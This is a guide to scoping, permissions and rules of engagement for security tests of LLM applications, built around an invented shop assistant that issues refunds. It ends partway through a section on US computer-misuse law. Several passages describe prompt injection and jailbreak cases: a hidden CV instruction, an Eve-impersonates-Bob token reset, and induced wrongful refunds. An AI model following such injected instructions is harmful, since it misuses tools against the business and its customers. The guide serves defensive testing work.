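# Scoping and rules of engagement for third-party security assessments of LLM applications

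## What is agreed before a penetration test, and what does a language model change?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security, within agreed limits, to show what an attacker could do. In a third-party test, an outside firm (the tester) attacks a system on behalf of the organisation that owns it (the client). Many of the tester's actions could be crimes without the client's permission, so the two sides agree in writing beforehand what the tester may attack and how.

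LLM applications are a newer target for penetration tests. They combine a large language model, which generates text by continuing the text it receives, with instructions, data, tools and ordinary software. Examples include customer-service assistants and coding helpers. Clients who commission a test of such a product usually start from procedures developed for networks and websites. Much of that practice also works for LLM applications, but some of it does not.

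Two documents set out what is agreed before a penetration test. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), written by working testers, covers preparation in *Pre-engagement Interactions*. Its official American counterpart is Special Publication 800-115 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008). Neither is new, but both are still in use. The US General Services Administration (GSA) cites both in its manual *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), and *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing by language models, takes its workflow from PTES.

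### Scans, audits and red teams

A vulnerability scanner is a program that probes a system and compares the responses with the signatures of known weaknesses. Scanners are fast, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that they have high rates of false positives, or reports of weaknesses that do not exist. They also rate each weakness separately, although several minor ones can add up to a serious one. A penetration tester exploits the weaknesses, singly or in combination, which is why GSA expects a test report to contain no false positives. A report with no findings is much weaker evidence than a confirmed weakness, because testers have a few weeks and a limited budget, while an attacker can take as long as necessary.

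An audit checks a system against a standard or policy, mostly by reading policies, diagrams, configurations and logs, which Scarfone and colleagues call examination. Examination seldom disturbs a running system and is better than testing at finding weaknesses in policy and configuration, though the two methods work best together. For example, a reviewer can read a firewall's rules and see that they permit something the organisation forbids, which a tester may never discover.

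Red teaming is the loosest of these terms. GSA uses a NIST definition, under which a red team exercise simulates an adversary's attempt to compromise an organisation's mission or business processes in real-world conditions, to assess the security of the whole organisation. The term is used more broadly for AI systems. The *Resources Library* of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, describes a manual of generative-AI red teaming that covers safety and robustness as well as security. Harmful or unreliable output can therefore count as a finding even if nobody has broken into anything. A client who asks for "AI red teaming" and a firm that quotes for a penetration test may expect different work.

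### From the scoping meeting to the signature

Preparation under PTES begins with a questionnaire. For a web application, the tester asks how many applications and login systems there are, whether source code and documentation will be available, and whether the client wants tests under different user roles. The tester uses the answers to estimate roughly how long the work will take, then adds 20% for interruptions. The number of targets is a poor measure of how much work a test requires. PTES gives the example of a hypothetical client who pays $100,000 for tests of a hundred addresses. At the same rate, testing one business-critical application would cost $1,000, and a firm that accepted that price would have a strong incentive to do poor work.

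The scoping meeting covers only what to test. PTES leaves costs and rules of engagement to other meetings because the discussion gets muddled otherwise. The parties have usually signed a contract already; if not, they should at least sign a non-disclosure agreement before going into detail.

This produces the list of targets, given as IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network), ranges of addresses, or domain names. Some clients resist providing the list because they would rather have the tester discover the network unaided, as an attacker would. PTES describes this as ideal but rules it out on legal grounds, since the tester might break into a machine and later learn that it belongs to a hospital or a government agency. Testers therefore check who owns every address before they start, for instance in the public registers of domain names. If a third party hosts a system,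 that party must also agree to the test.

The list also needs exclusions. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to list the systems that testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk, and to state prohibited activities in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation". These limits matter now because *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of how language models change the work of human penetration testers, found that out-of-scope testing increased sharply when the testers had a model to help them. That finding concerns the tester's own tools, so it is relevant whatever the target is.

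The client and tester next agree on the test's goals. Many clients buy a test because a rule requires it, but PTES treats compliance as the secondary goal. If a shop needs a test under the payment-card industry's standard, reaching the card numbers satisfies that secondary goal, but the primary goal is to show what such a breach would do to the business.

Agreed start and end dates protect the testing firm from unpaid work and the client from testers who keep their access too long. Unpaid work is most likely to be retesting after the client has made repairs, so PTES advises setting a contractual deadline for retesting, counted from delivery of the final report. GSA forbids its testers to keep any foothold in a system after the agreed window closes. The parties also draw up an emergency contact list, which should include all the testers and their manager, two technical contacts at the client,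 two more at each target organisation (which may not be the client), and one senior manager. PTES calls for two ways of reaching each person at any hour.

The client must sign a document that PTES calls the Permission to Test before work begins. It states the scope, records that the client knows what the testers will be doing, warns that testing can make systems unstable, and frees the tester from liability if systems crash. Scarfone and colleagues leave the use of lawyers to the organisation's discretion, but recommend them for every intrusive test, including penetration tests.

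The scope defines what the tester attacks, and the rules of engagement define how. PTES handles the two separately, while Scarfone and colleagues put both into one document and provide a seven-part template for it.

| Part of the template | What the parties write there |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Purpose, boundaries, assumptions, risks and the steps that will reduce them |
| Logistics | Names of staff, schedule and hours, the places testing may come from, equipment and tools |
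| Communication strategy | Meetings; in an incident, when to halt, whom to call and how to resume |
| Target system or network | Authorised systems, addresses and applications, and the exclusion list |
| Testing execution | Permitted and prohibited activities, whether testers may create or change files, handling of data |
| Reporting | Contents and frequency of reports |
| Signature page | Signatures of at least the test team leader and the client's senior management |

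The document authorises actions that the client's policies normally prohibit, such as breaking into a system. It is also where the parties agree in advance how to handle difficult cases. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to specify whether testers stop if they find traces of a real intruder, and who can authorise them to resume. If the aim is to reach medical records that the testers should not possess, PTES suggests proving access indirectly, with a screenshot of the database's structure and file permissions. Under GSA's rules, once the testers report a high-risk weakness, the system's owner agrees not to modify the system until the test ends or the testers consent. GSA's testers may not introduce new weaknesses or delete logs to cover their tracks.

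### Black box, grey box, white box

The client must also decide how much to tell the tester. In a black-box test, the tester starts with no knowledge of the system's internals. GSA considers a realistic black-box test very difficult to simulate, since a real attacker may study a target for months or years and most tests last a few weeks. GSA permits black-box tests only with its chief information security officer's approval.

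In a white-box test, the tester has unrestricted access, including source code and administrator accounts. Grey-box testing lies between white-box and black-box testing and is GSA's normal practice. The tester receives a network diagram, the system's security plan, a list of administrators, the results of earlier scans and one account for each type of user, and then attacks from the position of a user. This saves the time an attacker would spend on research. PTES similarly suggests that a full or partial white-box test may give the client more for the money, unless some rule requires a black-box test.

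The labels "white-box", "black-box" and "grey-box" are not fully standard. Scarfone and colleagues apply them to techniques for testing applications, where white-box means analysing the source code, black-box means working on the compiled program without the source code, and grey-box means doing both. Two parties could agree to a "grey-box test" and expect different things, so a list of what the tester will receive is safer than the label.

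### One request through an LLM application

Following a single request through an LLM application helps show what such a list would contain. In this invented example, an online shop has an assistant that answers questions and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back.

The customer's message first reaches ordinary software. A web server checks who has logged in, and the shop's code begins to assemble the prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt starts with the system prompt, the client's standing instructions to the model, which the client normally hides from users. Here they might tell the model to be courteous and to refund only faulty goods. The code then adds the earlier messages of the conversation and the customer's new one.

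The code then fetches documents or records and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, a step called retrieval. For the kettle, it looks up the order and the relevant paragraphs of the refund policy. Many applications keep their documents in a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning instead of exact words. Some also have a memory, which saves notes from one conversation for use in later ones.

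The finished prompt goes to the model, which often runs on the servers of the company that supplies it, the model provider. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates its answer by predicting one token after another. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that, as a result, current models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt, even though the programmer knows which is which.

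The model's output may be a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, meaning a function the model can call. To request a refund, the model generates a short piece of structured text that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. The shop's conventional software, not the model, makes the payment. Before paying, that software can check that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer and that the amount is right, if the shop built it to do so. In some products the request travels through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that connects assistants to outside tools or data.

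The application adds the tool's result to the prompt and runs the model again, and the customer reads that the refund is on its way. An agent is an application that chooses and carries out a series of such actions.

A grey-box tester of this assistant would want the system prompt, a list of its tools and their permissions, and its retrieval sources. None of these appears by name in the package GSA gives its testers.

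### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The whole prompt is one text, so anyone who can write part of it can try to insert instructions. Prompt injection is input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, as when a customer tells the shop's assistant that the refund rules no longer apply. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so even though the candidate never had access to the system.

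David C argues that it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Testers who come from web security tend to make this comparison. Databases distinguish commands from data, and programmers can enforce the distinction with parameterised queries, so SQL injection has become rare in websites. Language models do not make this distinction, and there may never be a complete remedy for prompt injection. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. The worst case is then whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. An attacker could issue refunds through the shop's assistant, but could do much less through one that can only summarise public web pages.

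It is harder to judge how often attackers succeed outside the laboratory. OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks to LLM applications again put prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) noted that few such incidents are on record. That is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of disaster, but prompt injection is still worth testing for, because a test is meant to find vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

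A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce output its safety rules forbid. A customer who persuades the shop's assistant to write malicious software has jailbroken it without affecting any orders or money. An injected instruction to refund the wrong order, by contrast, breaks no general rule about harmful content. An attacker may need a jailbreak to get an injected instruction past the model's refusals. But jailbreaks and injections need different fixes, so a client who cares about only one should say so in the scope.

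### What conventional scoping takes for granted

The procedures of PTES and of Scarfone and colleagues rest on three assumptions that a language model weakens.

The parties to a conventional penetration test can define its targets by listing machines and domains. Such a list may not be enough for the shop's assistant, because the system prompt, retrieved documents and tools may all be behind one web address, and the text that carries an attack may come from a page that isn't listed.

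Scarfone and colleagues write that testers can verify a repair only with a "mirror copy" of the original test. This depends on the same input giving the same result, but a language model may answer an identical prompt differently the next time.

In a conventional penetration test, the tester starts with little access and proves an attack worked by gaining more. Prompt injection can succeed without the assistant exceeding its existing permissions. For example, a shop's assistant that is allowed to issue refunds might be tricked into refunding the wrong person.

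## What exactly is the target?

A tester cannot tell what to attack from a request to "test our chatbot". Conventional assessments have the same problem. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Penetrationstests* (2026), a guide by Germany's IT security association, gives "our web applications" as an example of a target that is too vague and "our online shop" as a much better one. For an LLM application, even a description like "our online shop" needs more detail, because it names none of the parts that an attack might pass through.

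### From a chatbot to a list of components

Testers can build the list by following a request through the application and writing down everything that handles it. They can start with the five typical components named in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA): an input filter, the system prompt, an external knowledge base, the model and an output filter. IMDA wrote the kit for applications that generate text, so an assistant that also issues refunds needs a longer list. Devansh's *AI pentest scoping playbook* adds questions about memory, tools, logs and infrastructure. The table below combines the two.

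| Component | Access the tester needs | What a test without it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces: chat window, API, email, file upload | An account for each user role, and the API's documentation | Attacks through a less protected entrance |
| System prompt | The full text, and read access to the code that assembles the prompt | Passwords in the prompt, and security rules that exist only as wording |
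| Input and output filters | Their settings, and a way to run the application with and without them | Whether a filter or the model stopped an attack |
| Retrieval sources | A list of sources, a normal route for adding test documents, and direct queries to the index | Indirect prompt injection, and leaks between customers |
| Memory | Several accounts, lasting sessions, and a way to inspect and erase saved notes | Instructions planted in one conversation that take effect in another |
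| Tools and the identities they run under | Each function's inputs and permissions, the account it uses, and credentials for calling it directly | Missing checks behind the model |
| Connected services, such as MCP servers and payment systems | Test accounts or realistic substitutes | Ordinary software flaws, and damage outside the application |
| Logs | Read access to prompts, tool calls and alerts during the test | Actions that the reply doesn't mention, and personal data in the logs themselves |
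| Model | Its name, version and host, plus training data if the client trained it | Whether a weakness comes from the model or from the software around it |

The tester needs all this, even though an attacker sees only the chat window, partly because correct output can hide a fault. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly even though its retrieval step fetched irrelevant documents. In the equivalent security problem, an assistant declines to reveal another customer's address, but retrieval has already put the address in its prompt, and a differently worded request might extract it.

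The OWASP AI Exchange is a project that collects guidance on AI security. Its *AI security testing* counts a test as failed if retrieval returns data the user is not allowed to see, even if the model does not use it, and therefore recommends querying the index directly under different users' accounts. To test indirect prompt injection, the tester plants a document by a route an attacker could use, such as a wiki edit, and lets the application process it normally. The tester first checks that retrieval finds the document, then whether the model follows its instructions. Pasting the text into the prompt instead would skip the steps that might have blocked it. It is also worth deleting a document from its source to see whether the index still returns it.

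Tools need the same separate treatment. A tool may run under the customer's own account or a service account with wider powers. If the shop's refund tool uses an account that can refund any order, only a check in the shop's software prevents the assistant from refunding the wrong one. OWASP AI Exchange has testers send crafted requests straight to that software, bypassing the model. This shows whether the check exists, regardless of how the model behaves.

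Testers can easily leave filters out by accident. An attack sent directly to the model bypasses them, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending attacks through the application's API. IMDA also suggests disabling one component at a time and comparing the results. If a filter stops every attack, testing without it shows the client what could happen if it failed.

The target list should also include ordinary software. The testing firm SecureLayer7 cites a flaw in NLWeb, Microsoft's AI search tool, that let attackers read sensitive configuration files. It was a path traversal, an old kind of bug in which a request reaches files outside the folder it should stay in, and a tester who only typed prompts could easily have missed it. Ordinary break-ins can also change what a model does. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers attackers who alter the database that supplies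 retrieved text. *Critical AI Security Guidelines* warns that when one model approves another's work, an attacker who edits the approving model's prompt can subvert the approval.

Many companies would give the web application to one team and the model to another, and might buy a separate test for each. Conventional testing has long had this problem. Zeltser, in *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments*, observes that clients often test web applications and network services separately because different teams maintain and pay for them, so the tests fail to imitate a typical attacker. For the shop, an attack that starts in a document and ends in a refund would cross the boundary between the two tests, and neither tester would be responsible for it.

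Clients may have good reasons to exclude a component. When they exclude one, OWASP AI Exchange recommends that the testers report the gap explicitly so that nobody assumes the untested route is safe.

### How practitioners size the work

To estimate how long a test will take, the consultancy Include Security first asks what the model can access. According to its *LLMs in Applications*, a user who can reach the model can probably also reach any data or function the model can reach.

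Include Security applies this to a hypothetical support chatbot that has access to public help documents and to an API for resetting a user's security token. The documents add almost no attack surface because anyone may read them, but the API adds a lot. The system prompt tells the chatbot to reset a token only for its owner, so it refuses when a user called Eve asks it to reset Bob's token. Eve then claims that Bob made the request, and the chatbot resets the token and shows her the new one. The attack works because nothing outside the model checks whether a user is entitled to a reset.

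In the repaired design, the model only fills in the requested action. The user's credential is in a part of the request that the model cannot change, and the API checks it. The chatbot then lets Eve do only what she could already do without it. Include Security would schedule fewer hours for a model with minimal access and more for one with broad access. Two chatbots with the same tools may therefore need different amounts of testing, depending on where the checks are, although the tester still has to confirm that the checks work.

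This method also has to count each place that receives the model's output, because each one adds work. Include Security treats the output as untrusted, since an attacker may be able to influence it. A web page that displays it carelessly could run an attacker's script in someone's browser, and a program that passes it to the operating system could run an attacker's commands.

The method is weaker at accounting for who can write to the model. Include Security's example concerns a user who talks to the chatbot, but an assistant that summarises incoming email takes text from anyone who knows the address. An estimate should therefore include where the model's input comes from as well as what the model can reach.

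HackerOne, a company that sells penetration tests and bug-bounty programmes, uses a longer questionnaire. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* lists eight things that the company asks about:

- the number of AI functions
- retrieval or vector stores
- the number and type of agents
- differences in behaviour between user roles
- guardrails, such as filters and content policies
- the model or provider
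- rate limits in the application, the gateway and the provider's service
- whether the public can reach the application

Rate limits matter because they cap how many attacks a tester can send in a day. The cap is more of a constraint for a language model than for a website, because the model's results vary and the tester has to repeat attacks. User roles also multiply the work, since a prompt that fails for a customer may succeed for a member of staff. HackerOne calculates the hours from the answers and data on its past tests.

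The answers also determine whether the client needs an add-on to an ordinary application test or a standalone test. The add-on suits products in which AI is a supplement, such as a chat or summary feature. It covers prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, unsafe handling of output, system prompt leaks, misinformation, and excessive use of computing resources. The standalone test is for products that depend on AI. It adds the supply chain, poisoned data and models, excessive agency (an application with more power to act than it should have), weaknesses in vector stores, threats specific to agents, and AI safety. It also covers the shared topics in more depth. For prompt injection, HackerOne's methodology lists eight tasks for the add-on and fifteen for the standalone test.

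The shop needs the standalone test because its assistant retrieves documents and calls a refund tool, and HackerOne covers knowledge-base poisoning and tool abuse only in that test. The shop could easily choose the add-on by mistake, since the assistant looks like a chat feature in an existing website. 7ASecurity's *LLM Pentesting Checklist* (2026) draws a simpler distinction. Model risks are the main exposure if a system only answers questions, but agent risks also apply once it can call a tool, update a record or send a message. By that rule, the refund tool alone is enough to require the standalone test.

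### The provider's model

Most of the components in the table belong to the client, but the model often doesn't. When it doesn't, people disagree about whether it is a target.

The argument for leaving a rented model out of scope is that the client can't repair it. Zeltser suggests deciding whether a vulnerability is in scope by asking the client who is responsible for patching it, and for a rented model that is the provider. Devansh points out that a client who uses a provider's API cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or test how the provider trained it. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from the assessment firm Schellman, divides the work similarly. Established providers secure their own endpoints and networks, while the client protects its API keys, handles the output safely and monitors use. Testing the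 provider's service may also need the provider's permission.

However, an attacker does not care who owns the weak component. The client chose the model and can replace it, reduce its permissions or add a check on its output. According to OWASP AI Exchange, the organisation that builds and deploys a system is responsible by default and shares responsibility for components that others host. Zeltser also supports telling clients about weaknesses that someone else must fix.

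Much of this disagreement goes away if the scope distinguishes the model's behaviour inside the application from the provider's service. The shop's tester should attack the model through the assistant, with the shop's system prompt, documents and tools in place. If an injected instruction produces a refund, the shop has a problem it can fix, regardless of who trained the model. The provider's servers, other customers' accounts and the training process are out of scope.

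A client that runs or trains its own model has more to test. Schellman says a client that hosts a model should check its protections against unauthorised access. For a model the client has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data), testers should examine the training data, possible leaks of that data, and resistance to attacks aimed at the model's particular weaknesses. Some items in HackerOne's standalone list, such as manipulating a model's parameters, make sense only for clients that run or train their own model. A client that rents its model should ask the tester to remove these items or explain how they apply.

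### Harmful and false output

Testers also disagree about whether a security test should cover the application's output when nobody has broken into anything. HackerOne sells the two kinds of testing separately. Its penetration test uses a structured checklist to look for technical vulnerabilities, while its AI red teaming uses more creative methods and a more diverse team to look for bias, harmful output and guideline violations. IMDA similarly distinguishes cybersecurity red teaming, which examines the whole application, from content red teaming, which examines what it produces.

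There are two practical reasons for the split. First, harmful content is harder to judge. A tester can usually show that a refund went to the wrong account, but OWASP AI Exchange notes that whether a reply is harmful depends on the audience, what the client has told its users, and how easily they could find the same material elsewhere. Some of these judgements need a human reader or another model. Second, content testing needs many prompts. IMDA advises at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Twelve wide topics would take at least 1,200 prompts, before any repeats, and could use up much of the time meant for testing the tools and the index.

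OWASP takes the opposite view in its general guidance. Its *AI Testing Guide* (2025) covers bias, misinformation and unsafe behaviour as well as attacks, on the principle that "Security is not sufficient". Some clients also have a legal reason to include safety. British law requires regulated online services to assess the risks of their generative-AI functions and take proportionate steps to reduce them, according to Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*. Devansh, who also wants safety in scope, warns of legal risks from biased or abusive output.

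False output can cost money even without an attacker. In its guide to AI incidents, OWASP (2025) lists both the Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer and EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A penetration test limited to break-ins would cover exploits like EchoLeak but not misleading answers. The guide also has a section on distinguishing AI incidents from cyber incidents.

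In practice the boundary is already blurred. HackerOne assigns testing for bias to its red-teaming service, but the misinformation tasks in its add-on penetration test include checking for biased output, and its standalone test includes attempts to generate harmful content.

A security test can sensibly cover false or harmful output that an attacker can induce and either gain from or use against someone else. This would include a customer getting a shop's AI assistant to promise a television for one pound, particularly if the promise might bind the shop. General accuracy, bias and offensive language deserve a separate test with its own prompts and judges. A client that can afford only one of these tests should choose according to the damage it fears most, and state in the scope that the other is excluded.

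### Production or a copy

The last disputed boundary is whether the test takes place in production, the live system that customers use, or in a copy, often called a staging environment.

Testing a copy of the assistant is safer than testing the live one. A successful attack on the live assistant could send out real refunds, and a document planted in the live index could mislead customers until someone removes it. The testing firm Appsecco says in *LLM Integration Security Testing* that read-only code access and a staging environment are usually enough, and that it uses production only with the client's explicit approval. ITU Online's *LLM Security Testing* describes making the copy by cloning the model's configuration, removing real secrets, reproducing the routes to the tools, and using synthetic data where possible. A copy also lets the tester work before launch, when problems are easier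 to fix.

But changes that make a copy safer to test also make it less like the target. Synthetic customer records may lack the odd entries that cause a leak. Devansh warns that a retrieval system may be secure with one set of documents and leak personal data when the client adds another. A substitute payment system will make the assistant look more dangerous than it is if it accepts every request, or safer if it rejects unusual ones. Staging systems may also have older filters or broader permissions than production. OWASP AI Exchange therefore tells testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production.

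For most clients, the best arrangement is to attack a faithful copy and then confirm selected results in production. Appsecco's *AI Red Teaming for LLM Applications* recommends a similar order, with careful limits on any production testing. The shop's tester might try hundreds of refund attacks in staging, then use the live system only to check that its filters and permissions match, using a test account and a test order created by the shop. If the client can't build a good copy, a narrower test in production may be more informative than a thorough test of something customers never use. Before either test, the client should list every known difference between the two environments, because the tester can't discover them from the copy alone.

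### Recording the tested configuration

In a conventional test, the parties record which version of the software they tested. For an LLM application, they must also record components that do not look like software. Devansh recommends listing every testable component with its owner, version and environment. Four entries need particular care.

The scope should give the model's exact version identifier, because a provider may release several versions under one name or redirect the name to a newer version. If the provider offers no such identifier, the scope should give the name and the date. It should also list the settings that the application sends with each request. Temperature, for example, controls how random the choice of each token is, and so how much the answers vary. Limits on input and output length determine how much of a long conversation or document the model receives.

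The parties should record the system prompt word for word, because one added sentence about refunds can make an attack fail or create a new way for it to succeed. For the filters, they should record the product and version, which filters are on, and the thresholds at which they block a message. Otherwise, two testers could attack what the client calls the same assistant and get opposite results because one faced a strict filter and the other faced none. For the same reason, the parties should also record the tools' permissions and the date of the document index.

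The record is most useful at the retest. Suppose an attack on the shop's assistant succeeds in March, the shop rewrites its system prompt, and the attack fails in April. If the provider changed the model in between, the new prompt may not be why the attack failed. With both configurations on file, the tester can repeat the attack with the old prompt on the new model and see whether it still fails. If the old model is still available, the tester can also try the new prompt on it.

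Clients should also avoid changing the configuration during the test. Developers who would never replace a live database during a penetration test may still casually edit a prompt or adjust a filter, especially after they hear of a successful attack. If a change is urgent, the client should tell the tester when it took effect, so the tester can match each result to the version that produced it.

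## Whose permission is needed?

The client can authorize testing only of what it controls, and much of an LLM application belongs to other companies. Clients "do not speak for their third party providers", according to PTES.

The refund for the broken kettle involves several organizations. The shop controls its own code, system prompt and order records, but they sit on servers owned by a cloud host, such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google. The model belongs to a model provider, and the shop may reach it directly, through the cloud host or through another intermediary. A payment company makes the refund, and a courier may supply tracking data through its own MCP server. The order records also contain information about customers who don't know about the testing firm.

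Cloud hosts and large model providers publish standing rules on testing, so in many cases the client only has to comply with them. A smaller supplier may have none, and then the client has to write to it for permission.

PTES also tells testers to find out which countries the servers are in and to read those countries' laws, because individual testers will be held responsible for any violation. The servers can be harder to locate when a language model is involved. Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several providers, has a setting called cross-region inference, which processes requests in other regions. AWS also stores prompts and answers there for some models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

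### The cloud hosts' rules

Microsoft's undated *Security Testing Rules of Engagement* covers tests of any product, service or infrastructure that the company owns or manages, including its AI services. The rules apply equally to the owner of the tested resources and any consultancy working for that owner. LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard belong to Microsoft but have their own procedures.

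Since 15 June 2017, customers have not needed Microsoft's advance approval to test what they run on Azure, its cloud platform. The change did not apply to Microsoft's other cloud services. An outside firm still needs explicit written authorisation from the owner of the resources, which Microsoft will not grant on the owner's behalf.

Microsoft encourages testers to try to break out of "AI system boundaries", for example by bypassing the restrictions in a system prompt, as long as they stay inside their own tenant (a customer's separate area of the cloud) or one they have permission to test. If the shop ran its assistant on Azure, these rules would allow its tester to attack the refund instructions.

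The prohibitions are mostly familiar from conventional testing. Microsoft forbids denial-of-service attacks, phishing through its services, and the use of other people's passwords or keys, including leaked ones. Three further rules matter more for language models:

- Testers may not extract training data, model weights or configuration files without permission, so a scope that invites them to "get whatever you can out of the model" could put them in breach.
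- They may not run automated tests that generate excessive traffic. Microsoft gives no figure, and a tester who repeats each attack many times should agree a rate with the client.
- If they find a flaw in Microsoft's own service, they must report it immediately and go no further than the first proof that it exists.

Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt any attack, even one in a valid test. Azure's automatic abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate work. The customer should then reply with the authorisation and a description of the activity in scope, and the tester will lose less time if both are ready.

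Permission to attack the assistant may not cover every prompt. A 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required customers to test their applications thoroughly, but its content rules applied to inputs as well as outputs. A prompt containing working malware could violate such rules even if the tester only wanted to see whether a filter would catch it.

AWS instead lists the services that customers may test without approval. The list grew from eight entries in AWS's March 2022 policy to fourteen by November 2025, when the testing company Cobalt reproduced it in *What Is AWS Penetration Testing*. It covers conventional services such as virtual machines, databases and API gateways, but not Bedrock. AWS also forbids customers from assessing the AWS services themselves.

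A shop that uses Bedrock can therefore have its own servers and database tested without asking AWS. It is less clear whether a malicious prompt sent through Bedrock counts as a test of the shop's application or of Bedrock. The first reading seems more natural, because the tester is looking for weaknesses in the shop's instructions and tools. But the list does not settle the question, so the shop should ask AWS in writing and keep the answer.

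Whether a test needs approval can also depend on what it is called. AWS treats red-team exercises as "simulated events", and the customer must submit a form describing the plan, its risks and the desired outcome. A client who calls the job "AI red teaming" may therefore need an approval that a penetration test would not require. The form should describe what the tester will actually do. AWS wants at least 14 business days' notice for network stress tests that exceed its limits.

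According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, a customer can authorize testing only of its own accounts and resources. The 2022 policy made the customer responsible for the conduct of any testers it hired, and for damage to AWS or to other customers.

Google's rules are harder to reconcile. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* does not require notice of a penetration test if the test affects only the customer's own projects and complies with the acceptable use policy. However, that policy forbids customers from testing Google's services to "find limitations or vulnerabilities, or to evade filtering capabilities" unless their agreement expressly permits it. The policy's current text is newer than Google's archived October 2025 version. Breaches can lead to suspension or termination.

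The shop's tester could attack a filter that the shop wrote itself. The tester would apparently need a clause in the shop's contract to try to get past a filter that Google supplies with the model. A client that moves its assistant from Azure to Google Cloud should therefore not assume that last year's permission still applies.

### The model providers' rules

A client that rents a model through a cloud host has to satisfy both the host and the model provider. AWS tells customers to check the model provider's use policy before they build on Bedrock. A provider may lift some of its restrictions on request, but others are absolute.

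OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Both bans also appear in an earlier version. OpenAI does not define either phrase there. Yet OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their own applications, and suggests checking whether someone can easily redirect a feature through prompt injection.

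The two documents are compatible if the bans protect OpenAI's own safeguards and the recommendation concerns the developer's application. On that reading, the shop's tester may trick the assistant into a wrongful refund but needs OpenAI's agreement to jailbreak the model into writing malware. The distinction is sensible but can fail in practice, because a tester who combines an injected instruction with a jailbreak in one prompt attacks both the shop's application and OpenAI's safeguards.

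Clients who expect this problem can ask OpenAI for an exception. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, and each one applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. If the shop obtains an exception, it should make sure it also names the testing firm. Some clients may already have the permission they need, because express permissions in existing agreements still apply, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

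Anthropic words its policy differently. Its section on computer attacks exempts security testing by a system's owner or operator, or by anyone the owner authorises, subject to conditions. This exemption suits the attack on the shop's refund tool, because the shop owns the tool and can authorise the attack. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

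It helps less with the model, because the shop does not own Claude, Anthropic's model, and the exemption applies only to the section on computer attacks. Anthropic's 2025 policy separately prohibited jailbreaks and prompt injection intended to produce harmful output unless Anthropic had approved them. A tester who plans such attacks should get Anthropic's approval first.

Intermediaries can have stricter rules than the model providers. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* prohibits all prompt injection and jailbreaking without prior approval, because most providers' terms do not support red teaming. A client's managers may not know that their developers use such a service, so the tester should ask how each request reaches the model.

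### When the provider suspends the account

Providers automatically check for policy violations, and a tester's prompts can resemble an attacker's. On Bedrock, AWS may look for breaches of its own terms or the model provider's. If it finds a possible breach, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation, and may suspend access if nobody replies. Someone at the client should therefore check that mailbox daily during the test.

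OpenAI can block one user of an application without blocking the others if the developer sends a safety identifier, a code that distinguishes each user, with every request. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an identifier can permanently lose access to GPT-5 models after a high-confidence violation, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock it, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. These blocks concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so refund attacks are unlikely to trigger them, but a test that includes harmful content might.

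Losing a company account can disrupt a business, whatever the reason. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off a firm called Belo for an unspecified violation of its usage policy, leaving 60 employees without the service. Belo could respond only through an online form. If the shop's tester used the same account as its customer-facing assistant, a similar suspension would take the assistant offline.

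The tester should therefore use a separate project or account, with its own API keys and safety identifiers, and the provider should be able to see that it belongs to the client. This limits the damage but may not prevent it, since a provider can act against the whole organisation. If the provider blocks a test account, the client should contact the provider before opening another. OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts, and a tester who did so would appear to be evading a ban.

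### Computer-misuse law

Breaking a usage policy is usually a matter of contract. An attack on a system without its owner's permission can also be a crime.

In the United States, the main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits intentionally causing damage without authorisation by sending code or commands. Victims can also sue, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year.

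The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because that requires obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, and an improper motive is not enough.

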